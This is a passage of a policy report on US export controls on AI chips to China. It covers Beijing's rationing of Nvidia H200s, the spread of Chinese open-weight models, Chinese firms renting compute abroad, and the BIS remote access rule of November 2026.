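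Other defenders blame Washington, arguing that Beijing learned from years of controls, and above all from the sudden H20 ban, that American supply was unreliable. If they are right, the refusal is a result of the denial strategy and is weak evidence of how the dependence strategy would have worked if the United States had followed it from the start.

These explanations overlap, since a government could ration because the H20 ban made it distrustful. But they lead to different expectations about the next few years.

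| Event | If Beijing has rejected American chips | If Beijing is rationing or bargaining | If American controls caused the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei runs short of memory in 2027 | Restrictions stay | Approvals increase | Approvals increase little while supply looks unreliable |
| Washington offers Blackwell chips | Beijing refuses them too | Beijing accepts, perhaps in limited numbers | Beijing fears another cutoff and stays cautious |
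| Several years pass without new American restrictions | No change | Purchases follow China's own supply | Purchases gradually recover |

### What the evidence favors so far

Beijing seems to be rationing American chips rather than rejecting them outright. It has approved about 10,000 H200s each for several companies, and it reportedly plans to allow limited purchases for training, which is the work that Huawei's chips do worst and where switching to other chips is hardest.

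Chinese companies themselves clearly still want Nvidia's chips. Sellers on the mainland could ask more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips that companies could not legally import. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. The orders are worth more than $35 billion at list price, according to AsiaOne. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25.

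The graphics cards may be a better test of Beijing's intentions than the H200. If officials let most of them in, China is still willing to buy American chips on a large scale and objects to something particular about the H200, such as the license conditions or its competition with Huawei's best products. If officials block the cards too, it becomes much more likely that Beijing is rejecting American chips in general. The $35 billion in orders is evidence of demand from companies but not yet of Beijing's approval, because an order commits the buyer to little until the goods arrive.

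Beijing has kept its restrictions despite strong demand. It loosened them a little in August, then held firm until Nvidia stopped shipping, even as prices on the mainland rose. A mainland company without an approval had to pay about $900,000 for a server whose eight chips would cost $200,000 from Nvidia at the assumed price, while the same chips sat unused in Hong Kong. Beijing let companies bear this cost for months, so it probably isn't bluffing.

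There is less evidence that Beijing is holding out for a particular concession than that it is simply rationing. Washington was already making concessions that did not depend on chip purchases. In June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off on restricting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, to avoid raising tensions. If Beijing can get such restraint without buying H200s, it has little reason to buy them as a favor.

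The order of events gives some support to the argument that American controls caused the refusal. Chinese companies bought H20s in large numbers before the April 2025 ban, even while regulators were encouraging DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and bought almost none after the ban ended. Even the $2.4 billion quarter in 2026 brought Nvidia only about half as much as the quarter in which the ban was imposed, although the chip it was selling was much stronger and more expensive. Tesla and Apple, the examples Patel raised with Huang, faced no American controls of this kind, and they lost ground in China without a comparable block on imports.

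But Lutnick's remark about addiction, the White House's proposal for location checks and the growth of Huawei's output all date from 2025 too, and China was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls. American policy probably made Beijing refuse sooner and more firmly, but nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe what China would have done without that policy.

Even if the controls caused most of the refusal, selling chips now might not work. Any new offer has to overcome Beijing's distrust, and a few months of licenses with strict conditions were unlikely to do that. Restrictions from Congress would confirm Beijing's suspicion. Supporters of the dependence strategy who take this explanation seriously should want a long period of steady policy and expect few sales at first.

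Beijing's policy in 2026 is therefore best described as rationing, motivated partly by distrust of Washington. This is awkward for both American strategies, because Beijing lets in the chips that help China most, those for training, while keeping much of the larger inference market for Huawei, whose software improves as more developers use it. Beijing can approve more H200s when Huawei falls short and fewer when it catches up, so it would control how much, and for how long, China depends on Nvidia.

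## Chinese open-weight models as a test of the stack strategy

The case for spreading the American technology stack assumes that whoever supplies the chips also shapes the models and applications above them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, provide a test. If the assumption holds, Chinese models should spread mainly where Chinese chips do, but they have spread much further. By November 2026, Chinese models handled more than half of the traffic on OpenRouter, a large international marketplace for AI models. Huawei's AI chip output for the year was only about 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and most of it went to buyers in China.

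### Where the leading models stand

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among open-weight models as of December 3. For each model, the article finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Chinese developers therefore lead American ones by about three months in open-weight models, and trail the best closed models by about the same. The real gap to closed models may be larger, since American companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

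Epoch AI finds a similar gap on a second index, where the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Results on individual tests vary more. At its launch in October, Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). But it ranked only 13th overall on Agent Arena, which judges models by how users react during real tasks, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

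Raschka gives no current scores for DeepSeek or for Qwen, Alibaba's model family. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi outranked DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 in October. However, DeepSeek has much more traffic than Kimi, and Qwen has far more downloads than any other open-weight family.

### Traffic and spending

OpenRouter gives developers a single connection to models from dozens of companies. In the week ending November 22, 2026, it processed 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion of them, or 53 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone handled 65 trillion. The three American models in the top nine handled 9 percent. The remaining 38 percent went to less-used models whose country of origin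 the article does not give, so the total Chinese share was between 53 and 91 percent.

A year earlier the share was much smaller. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied records of more than 100 trillion tokens on the platform, which included the model and length of each request but not its text. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent of weekly tokens in the year to November 2025, with a low of 1.2 percent in late 2024 and close to 30 percent in the highest weeks. The 2026 figure may include some closed Chinese models, but that can hardly explain an increase of this size.

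Chinese developers do less well in revenue. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries handled 78 percent of tokens in the week of November 23, while closed models still took nearly three quarters of spending. If closed models had 22 percent of the tokens and 74 percent of the money, their average price per token relative to open-weight models was

(0.74 / 0.22) / (0.26 / 0.78) ≈ 10.

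Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of spending on software implementation, the largest spending category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026).

Token counts also exaggerate how many people have chosen a model. Most traffic now comes from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task and resend much of the earlier text at each step. In October the average agent request had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. A few heavy users can therefore change the national shares considerably by moving their agents to a cheap model.

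OpenRouter's figures exclude usage through model companies' own services, large cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. A developer who uses only Claude has little reason to use a marketplace like OpenRouter, so the figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. They are better evidence about developers who compare models and can switch easily, many of whom now use Chinese models.

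### Downloads and derivative models

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there for the ATOM Project, which seeks more investment in open models. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. A year earlier, American models had led with 177 million downloads, compared with 97 million for Chinese models.

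Qwen accounts for 942 million downloads, or 82 percent of the Chinese total. It owes its lead largely to small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and many developers use them for experiments and automated software tests. Each automated request counts as a download, whereas a company that serves millions of customers may need to download a model only once.

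To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 20 after 180 days, making it one of the most successful releases in the study, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. American open-weight models can therefore win in their size class, even though Qwen's small models dominate total downloads.

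The 2025 baseline comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's internal records for 851,000 models of all kinds, including image and speech models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese ones had 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent. The study counted one download per user per day and left out downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps requesting old models that nobody really uses.

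That lead looks small partly because individuals and international online groups had uploaded the models behind 58 percent of the downloads. China had 40 percent of the rest and the United States 37 percent. Many of these individuals and groups adapt or compress other developers' models, so their totals include downloads that one could also credit to Alibaba, DeepSeek or Meta. Each country's share therefore depends a good deal on whether one credits the uploader or the original developer.

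Derivative models are better evidence that someone is building on a model. A developer makes one by training an existing model further, for example on legal documents or a new language. Lambert and Brand find that 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, nearly all of them Qwen, up from 10 percent in November 2023. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded models that had just been repackaged. But companies usually keep their derivatives private, so the count misses them, and it gives a hobbyist's upload the same weight as a model that a bank relies on.

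None of these figures measures which chips people use. A developer in Germany can download Qwen and adapt it on an Nvidia chip without buying anything from a Chinese company.

### Researchers, organizations and app users

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI research papers, looked separately at papers that used only one family of models. In these papers, Qwen accounted for half of all open-weight choices, and Chinese families as a whole for 60.5 percent. Qwen appeared in 22 percent of the papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9 percent, and OpenAI's open-weight models in 0.7 percent. Researchers need models they can inspect and change, so their habits may differ from those of businesses.

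Adoption by companies and governments is the hardest kind to measure, because an organization that runs a downloaded model on its own servers creates no web traffic and no tokens on OpenRouter. Restrictions are easier to see. Australia, Germany and the United States have sought to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks, and Microsoft has banned its employees from using it, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Banning DeepSeek's chatbot does not necessarily end the use of its models, though, because a company can still run the weights on its own servers.

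Microsoft estimates AI use by country from the data its products send back, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates use a generative AI product, the highest share in the world. The previous edition, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), also estimated DeepSeek's market share by country, at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, but low in North America and Europe. People in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing AI services and has to infer what people do on devices without its software, so the exact shares are uncertain.

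American services are restricted or hard to reach in several of DeepSeek's best markets. The chatbot is also free, and ClickOrlando notes that in many places its popularity coincided with its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Phones and prices therefore explain where DeepSeek is popular better than AI chips do.

Web traffic data are older but more favorable to the United States. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a report for the think tank RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits from 135 countries to American and Chinese AI websites. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months. By August it had fallen to about 7 percent, leaving American services with 93 percent. These numbers leave out models that organizations download and run themselves, as Conversable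 Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) points out.

Different dates partly explain the contrast with OpenRouter, but the users also differ. Most people who visit a chatbot's website use the free version, so a lower price per token gives them no reason to switch. Developers pay for every token and can often change models by editing a line or two of code.

### Who supplies each layer

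DeepSeek's chatbot shows how the layers come apart. Consider someone who used it in 2025 on a Huawei phone, when it ran on R1:

| Layer | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Phone | Huawei (China) |
| Application | DeepSeek (China) |
| Model | DeepSeek (China) |
| Chips that ran the model | Probably both Nvidia (United States) and Huawei (China) |
| Programming platform for training | Nvidia's CUDA (United States) |
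| Chips that trained the model | Nvidia (United States), made by TSMC (Taiwan) |

American technology was essential to the model's training, but the user dealt only with Chinese companies. Nvidia earned money from its chips but gained no say over the chatbot's answers or who could use it. Cutting off DeepSeek's chip supply later would not have withdrawn the model either, because every downloaded copy would keep working. By Lambert and Brand's count, users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 24.8 million times by May 2026.

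In a third country the split can go further. Suppose a company in India wants to offer Kimi K3.1 Pro to its customers. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the company needs

1,400 / 141 = 9.9,

or at least ten H200s just to hold the model. In practice it would probably use two servers with eight chips each, to leave room for users' conversations. It can download the weights from Hugging Face and run them with the open-source engine vLLM, for which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page includes instructions. Nvidia then sells the chips, Moonshot supplies the model and an Indian company owns the application.

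Moonshot may earn little from this arrangement, depending on its license, but it gains users who know its model and may build products around it. The United States gains chip revenue, and India's programmers keep using CUDA. Whether America has won this customer depends on whether one counts chips or models. David Sacks counts both, since he defines success as most of the world running on American chips and models.

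Washington can try to tie the layers together by contract, as it does with the packages in its export program. If BIS literally enforced the January 2026 rule's limits on publishing weights, the United States would have some control over a Chinese model through the chip it was trained on. But a developer that wants to publish its weights could avoid the limits by training on Ascend chips or on Nvidia chips already in China, so the rule may weaken the dependence it was meant to use.

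### Whether Chinese models help Huawei sell chips

Jensen Huang's warning to Patel, that models optimized for Huawei would lead foreign users to buy its chips, reverses the usual stack argument.

DeepSeek has moved in that direction, but its releases have not excluded Nvidia's customers. V4 ran well on CUDA from its first day, even though Nvidia had no early access. V4.1 Flash was already among the most-used models on OpenRouter before December, when DeepSeek published its code for serving the model on Ascend. China Telecom designed Xing4.1-Preview for Ascend and trained it on Ascend, so it is closer to an Ascend-first model, but it was not among the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week to November 22.

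An early advantage in software may also be short-lived. AMD needed less than a month to tune V4 for its chips, and a buyer who expects to use a chip for four or five years will not usually choose it for a one-month head start. But if several leading Chinese developers choose number formats and model structures that suit Ascend, other chips may run their models less efficiently for years, even with good software.

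Foreign customers also have to be able to buy Ascend chips, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand from Chinese developers, and there is little sign of large exports. Microsoft says Huawei promotes and deploys DeepSeek in African markets through partnerships and telecommunications services, but does not report shipments of Ascend systems there. Huawei can spread a chatbot without exporting AI chips because users' phones only need a connection to a data center elsewhere.

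So far, Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. If Huawei has enough chips to export at scale by 2030, it could approach companies that already depend on Qwen or DeepSeek and offer them chips that run those models well. Huang's argument is more plausible for that period than for the present.

### How sellers and deniers read the evidence

Defenders of chip sales can accept that Chinese models will spread and still argue that the models should at least run best on American chips. In the Indian example, Nvidia gets the order and wants to keep getting orders like it. A Chinese developer that trains on H200s will probably design its next model with Nvidia's hardware in mind, which benefits Nvidia wherever people use the model.

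This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show that sales inside China are necessary. Open-source projects such as vLLM already do much of this work, and they have a strong reason to support a popular model as long as most of the world's AI chips are Nvidia's. Selling H200s to Chinese developers might make the work easier, but it would also help them build the next model.

Supporters of denial argue that the United States sold the equipment used to build its own competitors. DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 with 50,000 Nvidia chips, including 30,000 H20s. R1 did not take users from any particular American company, but it gave Chinese AI its first large audience abroad.

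The H20s' contribution was smaller than their number suggests. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 30,000 of them equal about 4,500 H100s. If the other 20,000 chips matched the H100 in arithmetic, as the H800 does, the H20s supplied

4,500 / (4,500 + 20,000) = 18 percent

of the total. This somewhat understates their value, because DeepSeek trained R1 partly by having it write many answers and rewarding the good ones, and writing answers is inference, which the H20 does well. Still, most of the arithmetic came from stronger chips, which Chinese buyers had acquired legally before the rules of October 2023 or by smuggling.

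A ban would have to be very strict to prevent a model like R1. Its 30,000 H20s were about 2 percent of the nearly 1.5 million that Chinese buyers acquired, so halving the sales would have left more than enough for DeepSeek. A partial restriction does more to limit how many models Chinese companies can train at once and how many customers they can serve from their own data centers.

Open weights weaken even that limit, because foreign users supply their own computing power. If Moonshot has too few chips to serve India, an Indian company can run Kimi on chips it bought from Nvidia. Denying chips to China may slow the development of the next Chinese model, but it does not restrict the use of models already published in countries where American chips are on sale. Washington could restrict that use only by attaching conditions to chip exports to those countries, which would make American chips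 less attractive to the customers it hopes to win from Huawei.

American companies can also compete directly for these users with their own open-weight models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do so, since more useful free models increase demand for chips. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra was one of three American models in OpenRouter's top nine in November. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is about three months behind Kimi, a much smaller gap than the one between Huawei's chip production and Nvidia's.

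## Renting chips abroad as a revocable form of dependence

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that this rented compute equals about 1.03 million H100s, or 37 percent of all compute available to Chinese companies. Renting comes closer than selling to creating a dependence that Washington could end at will, because a customer who loses access has no chips left to use. Since November 2026, however, large rentals have required a license.

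### How renting escaped the controls

A data center company in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers. A developer in Beijing rents some of them over the internet, for an hour or for several years, and uploads its code and data. The chips run the code in Malaysia, and the developer downloads the results.

Until November 2026, the American rules mostly covered the shipment of the chips, not their later use. BIS concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Malaysian company could therefore serve a customer that Nvidia could not have sold the same chips to.

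The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did restrict who could own the chips. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a license to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026) confirmed this in May, after exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. The guidance also let legitimate data center operators keep using the chips they had.

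A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Norwegian data center run by the British company Nscale (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*). The subsidiary would have needed a license to buy the chips.

### The case for renting over selling

CNAS compares a sold chip to a generator. A rented chip is more like electricity from a utility, because the provider can cut it off. If chip sales ended, a steady buyer's stock of American chips would be only 5 percent smaller after three months than if sales had continued. If every foreign data center ended Chinese access, Chinese companies would lose 37 percent of their compute on the first day.

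Rented chips are also easier to monitor than sold ones. The owner of the data center knows who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Thousands of chips running together for weeks are probably training a large model, even if the owner can't see which one. Once a sold chip is in a Chinese data center, American officials have to rely on the buyer's reports or on tracking software that Beijing distrusts.

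Another advantage of renting is that Beijing has less control over it. Chinese officials kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland by withholding import approval, which a chip in Malaysia does not need. Chinese companies were renting about a million H100 equivalents abroad while only tens of thousands of H200s reached them at home. Renting is the only way of keeping Chinese developers on CUDA that they have clearly adopted on a large scale. Beijing could still discourage it, for example through its limits on sending data abroad.

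A weakness in the argument is that the power to end access belongs to the data center's owner. Before November 2026, Washington had no general rule that could compel a Malaysian or British company to use that power. The owner may also depend on its customer. Morales reports that ByteDance's subsidiary provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and a company in that position would be very reluctant to cut its customer off.

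Customers also know that their access can be revoked. In the invented example of a developer deciding whether to leave Nvidia, the developer moved training to Huawei once the chance of a cutoff exceeded 50 percent. If suddenly losing rented chips hurts the developer twice as much as an end to chip sales, that threshold falls to 25 percent. A cautious company will therefore rent chips only for work it can safely interrupt, which limits how much pressure a cutoff can exert.

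### What remains after a cutoff

Supporters of denial reply that a rented chip trains a model just as well as an owned one, and the developer keeps the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes in compressed form. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a file of that size takes

1,400 × 8 / 10 = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes, to download. After that, ending access does nothing to the model.

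Even a developer that loses access to rented chips in the middle of a training run may be able to finish the run elsewhere. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training in case a chip fails, and a developer that has kept a copy at home can resume from it when it finds other chips. To prevent a dangerous model, Washington would have to recognize the run as dangerous and stop it early. The data center's owner can see that a large run is under way but may have no way to judge what the model will be able to do.

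Inference looks more promising for the dependence strategy, since a company that serves customers from rented chips needs those chips every day. But the company can move a finished model to other chips. Companies that own H20s could move at least part of their service home, though they might have to run it more slowly or turn customers away.

The loss of 37 percent on the first day therefore overstates the leverage. A cutoff would slow the next generation of Chinese models and disrupt some services, but models already trained would remain in use. Renting is still clearly better than selling for anyone who wants the option to cut off access, because a buyer keeps the chips as well as the models.

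There is also a risk that rented chips will be moved to China. American authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, has diverted Nvidia chips there.

### How much is at stake

Good figures for the share of Chinese training that takes place abroad are lacking, but ChinaTalk's estimates allow a rough calculation of capacity. Leaving out the H20, which is poor for training, Chinese companies have about 236,000 H100 equivalents of legally imported chips and 452,000 of smuggled ones. Almost all of these are American. With the 1.03 million they rent, the rented share of their American training capacity is

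1.03 / (1.03 + 0.236 + 0.452) = 60 percent.

ChinaTalk's range for rented compute, 600,000 to 1.8 million, gives a share of 47 to 72 percent. The share of actual training is probably lower, because companies use some rented chips for inference and some Chinese chips for training. ChinaTalk also doubts that rented chips are suitable for the largest runs.

The revenue at risk is also uncertain. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100 equivalent, ChinaTalk's central estimate implies

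1.03 million × $2 × 8,760 hours = $18 billion

a year, and its range implies $11 billion to $32 billion. That money goes to data center owners. Nvidia would lose later chip orders, unless other customers took the capacity. One indication of the size of those orders is the $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed mentioned by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

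### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS published its remote access rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. BIS attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

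The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent to certain customers, but it does not declare renting to be an export. A supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Knowledge in American export law includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking who will use the chips.

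The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It is equivalent to about 330 of the stronger B200s, which have about 36,000 TPP each. BIS also adds up the computing power of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting one large cluster between two buildings.

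Coverage depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. The rule also covers later changes in use, so a data center that buys chips for local customers needs a license if it then rents them to a Chinese company above the limit. The rule still applies if the chips are put into a foreign-made server, even if they are a small part of the server's value.

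The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the final customers are. It exempts American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, and exporters' first monthly reports on such shipments were due on December 1, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The restriction on serving Chinese companies still applies to American-owned data centers abroad.

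These invented cases show how the two requirements combine:

| Data center | Compute for Chinese customers | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A Norwegian company rents 700 H200s to a Chinese developer | 11.1 million TPP | No |
| The company rents out 400 H200s at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million TPP | Yes, because the sites count together |
| A Malaysian company buys 700 H200s for local banks | None | Yes, because of the country |
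| An American company buys 2,000 H200s for its data center in Malaysia | None | No, but the exporter has to report |
| The American company rents half of them to Alibaba | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| A Norwegian company rents 2,000 B200s to ByteDance, only to choose videos for users | 72 million TPP | No, because of an exemption |

The exemption in the last case is for commercial recommender systems, which select the products or posts that a user sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security than advanced AI models. But the chips that run recommender systems can also train language models, and ByteDance does both. Enforcing the exemption requires checking what the chips are used for, and the data center's owner may have neither the means nor much reason to check.

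Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. This threat will work best on operators that plan to keep buying American chips. An operator that has all the chips it needs has less to fear, at least until they become outdated. The durability of chips therefore weakens American leverage over data centers, as it does over China.

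Existing operators may also face a dispute over their past conduct. Morrison Foerster reports that, in the rule, BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion could draw attention to what it did before November by applying for a license.

### What the rule does to each strategy

Supporters of denial see the rule as closing a large gap. John Moolenaar said it signals that America is serious about closing loopholes China had exploited "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). Tang notes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that the House had already passed its own remote access bill.

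If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips and could not replace them, their compute would fall from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million H100 equivalents. Using the earlier formula and assumptions, this would delay them by about eight months, compared with a gain of about five months from the H200s in Hong Kong. The rule would therefore deny China more compute, if fully enforced, than those H200s could add.

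The actual effect will be smaller, because Chinese companies can keep renting below the limit. However, they would have to spread their current rentals over about 1,360 unlinked data centers to keep them all. That might work for inference, but a large training run needs connected chips. A cluster just below the limit has roughly an eighth of the computing power of the one China Telecom used for Xing4.1-Preview, so work that takes a month on China Telecom's cluster would take about eight months on the smaller one. Companies can also conceal their identity by renting through intermediaries, and how often that succeeds will depend on the data centers' customer checks.

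The rule mostly hurts the dependence strategy. It restricts the access that Washington could most easily have ended later, while H200 sales, which leave the chips in China for good, can still be licensed. Some of the demand will probably shift to smuggled chips, to Huawei, or to legal purchases if Beijing allows them, and all three are harder to revoke than a rental contract. The rule also gives Chinese developers another reason to think American supply is unreliable.

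The exclusion for American companies encourages them to own the chips in Southeast Asia and Brazil, and Washington can more easily order an American company than a Malaysian one to stop serving a customer. That would be useful to someone who wanted China to depend on rented chips, but the same rule requires those companies to get a license before serving large Chinese customers. The new restrictions apply to overseas data centers, so under this rule a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips inside the United States, where Washington could most easily end access.

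Licensing could still make renting a source of leverage. Before November, mainly private companies could revoke access, and they had an interest in continuing it. BIS can now approve a data center's Chinese customers on conditions, such as reports on large training runs, and withdraw approval if relations worsen. If it refuses nearly all applications, the rule amounts to denial. Existing services need approval before the February deadline to continue legally, and BIS's decisions on them will be the first real evidence of whether it intends leverage or denial.

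## Selling a fixed distance behind the frontier

One compromise between selling and denying is to let China buy chips that trail the best by a set margin. With the right margin, the chips would be good enough to keep Chinese developers on CUDA but too weak to threaten the American lead. Versions of this policy measure the margin from the best American chip, the best chip China makes in volume, or a threshold written into a rule. Some also limit how many chips China can buy, which probably matters more than the choice of baseline.

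### The old sliding scale

American officials took a similar approach to chipmaking equipment long before anyone restricted AI chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that licensing officials aimed to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial factories. No regulation mentioned this margin. The departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied having such a goal, although the under secretary responsible had described the practice in 2001.

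Chinese factories were seven to ten years behind American ones in 1986, but the margin had shrunk to two years or less by 2002. Of the 33 countries in the main export-control arrangement, only the United States worried about China buying this equipment, and European, Japanese and American chipmakers were helping to build Chinese factories. A seller can keep a customer a fixed distance behind only if nobody else offers something better, and the company that would do so for AI chips is Huawei.

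Jake Sullivan rejected the old approach for the Biden administration in a speech on September 16, 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead under the "sliding scale", but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The export lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Under the sliding scale, officials could approve a chip once it was old enough, but Sullivan's standard sets no such threshold, since almost any useful chip narrows the lead a little. Three weeks after the speech, BIS issued the first controls on AI chips.

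Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the July 2025 decision to release the H20 as a turn back toward the sliding scale, away from the Biden policy it calls "freeze-in-place." Ben Thompson's *AI Chips*, published in Stratechery, likewise describes the December 2025 decision on the H200 as a return to longstanding American policy, and supports it.

### What to measure from

Howard Lutnick measured from the American frontier when he defended the H20 as America's fourth-best chip. This is convenient because American officials know what American chips can do, but the result depends on the unit. The H20 and the H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so a rule that counts generations treats them alike, although the H200 calculates almost seven times as fast. Nvidia also decides when a new generation begins, so a two-generation gap is four years if Nvidia starts one every two years,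 and two years if it starts one annually. Counting months is also unreliable because a newer chip isn't always faster. The H200 came out in 2024 with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 from 2022.

Representative Moolenaar, one of the critics of the H20 decision, wants to measure from Chinese chips instead. In August 2025 he sent Lutnick a proposal for a "rolling technical threshold", which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published. Its main terms are:

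- American companies could sell chips up to marginally better than the most advanced chip China can make at a commercially relevant scale.
- BIS would compare chips on TPP, TPP relative to silicon area, the speed of their links and memory bandwidth.
- Intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year so that BIS could reset the limit.
- China's total computing power, from its own production and from American sales, could not exceed 10 percent of the American total.
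- The same limit would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. These companies would log the work and could block frontier training runs.

This design depends on estimating Chinese production correctly. Moolenaar's letter used the Commerce Department's projection of Huawei's 2025 output, which was a quarter of Epoch AI's current estimate. Officials also have to decide which chips count as Chinese. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that Huawei's 910C was a misleading measure of Chinese ability because Huawei had illegally obtained chips for it from Taiwan.

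A fixed number, such as the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 TPP, is the easiest limit to apply, but it becomes outdated as chips improve. The United States once limited exports of powerful computers in this way. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a second report with that title, counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002. Together they raised the limit almost a thousandfold, doubling it about every ten months. To justify the last increase, the government relied on an industry forecast that computers at the new limit would soon be widely available, and named ten companies that would make them. By May 2002, only one of the ten was doing so. Moolenaar's threshold carries a similar risk, because Nvidia could sell better chips if officials overestimated how good Huawei's are.

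The permitted chip falls further behind the frontier every year, which is useful to someone who shares Sullivan's aim but a defect for someone who wants China to depend on American chips. Once Huawei makes a better chip than the rule allows Nvidia to sell, the remaining attraction of Nvidia's chip is CUDA.

### How much weaker the chip is

If chip performance doubles every T years, a lag of L years leaves the buyer with a chip that is weaker by a factor of

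2^(L/T).

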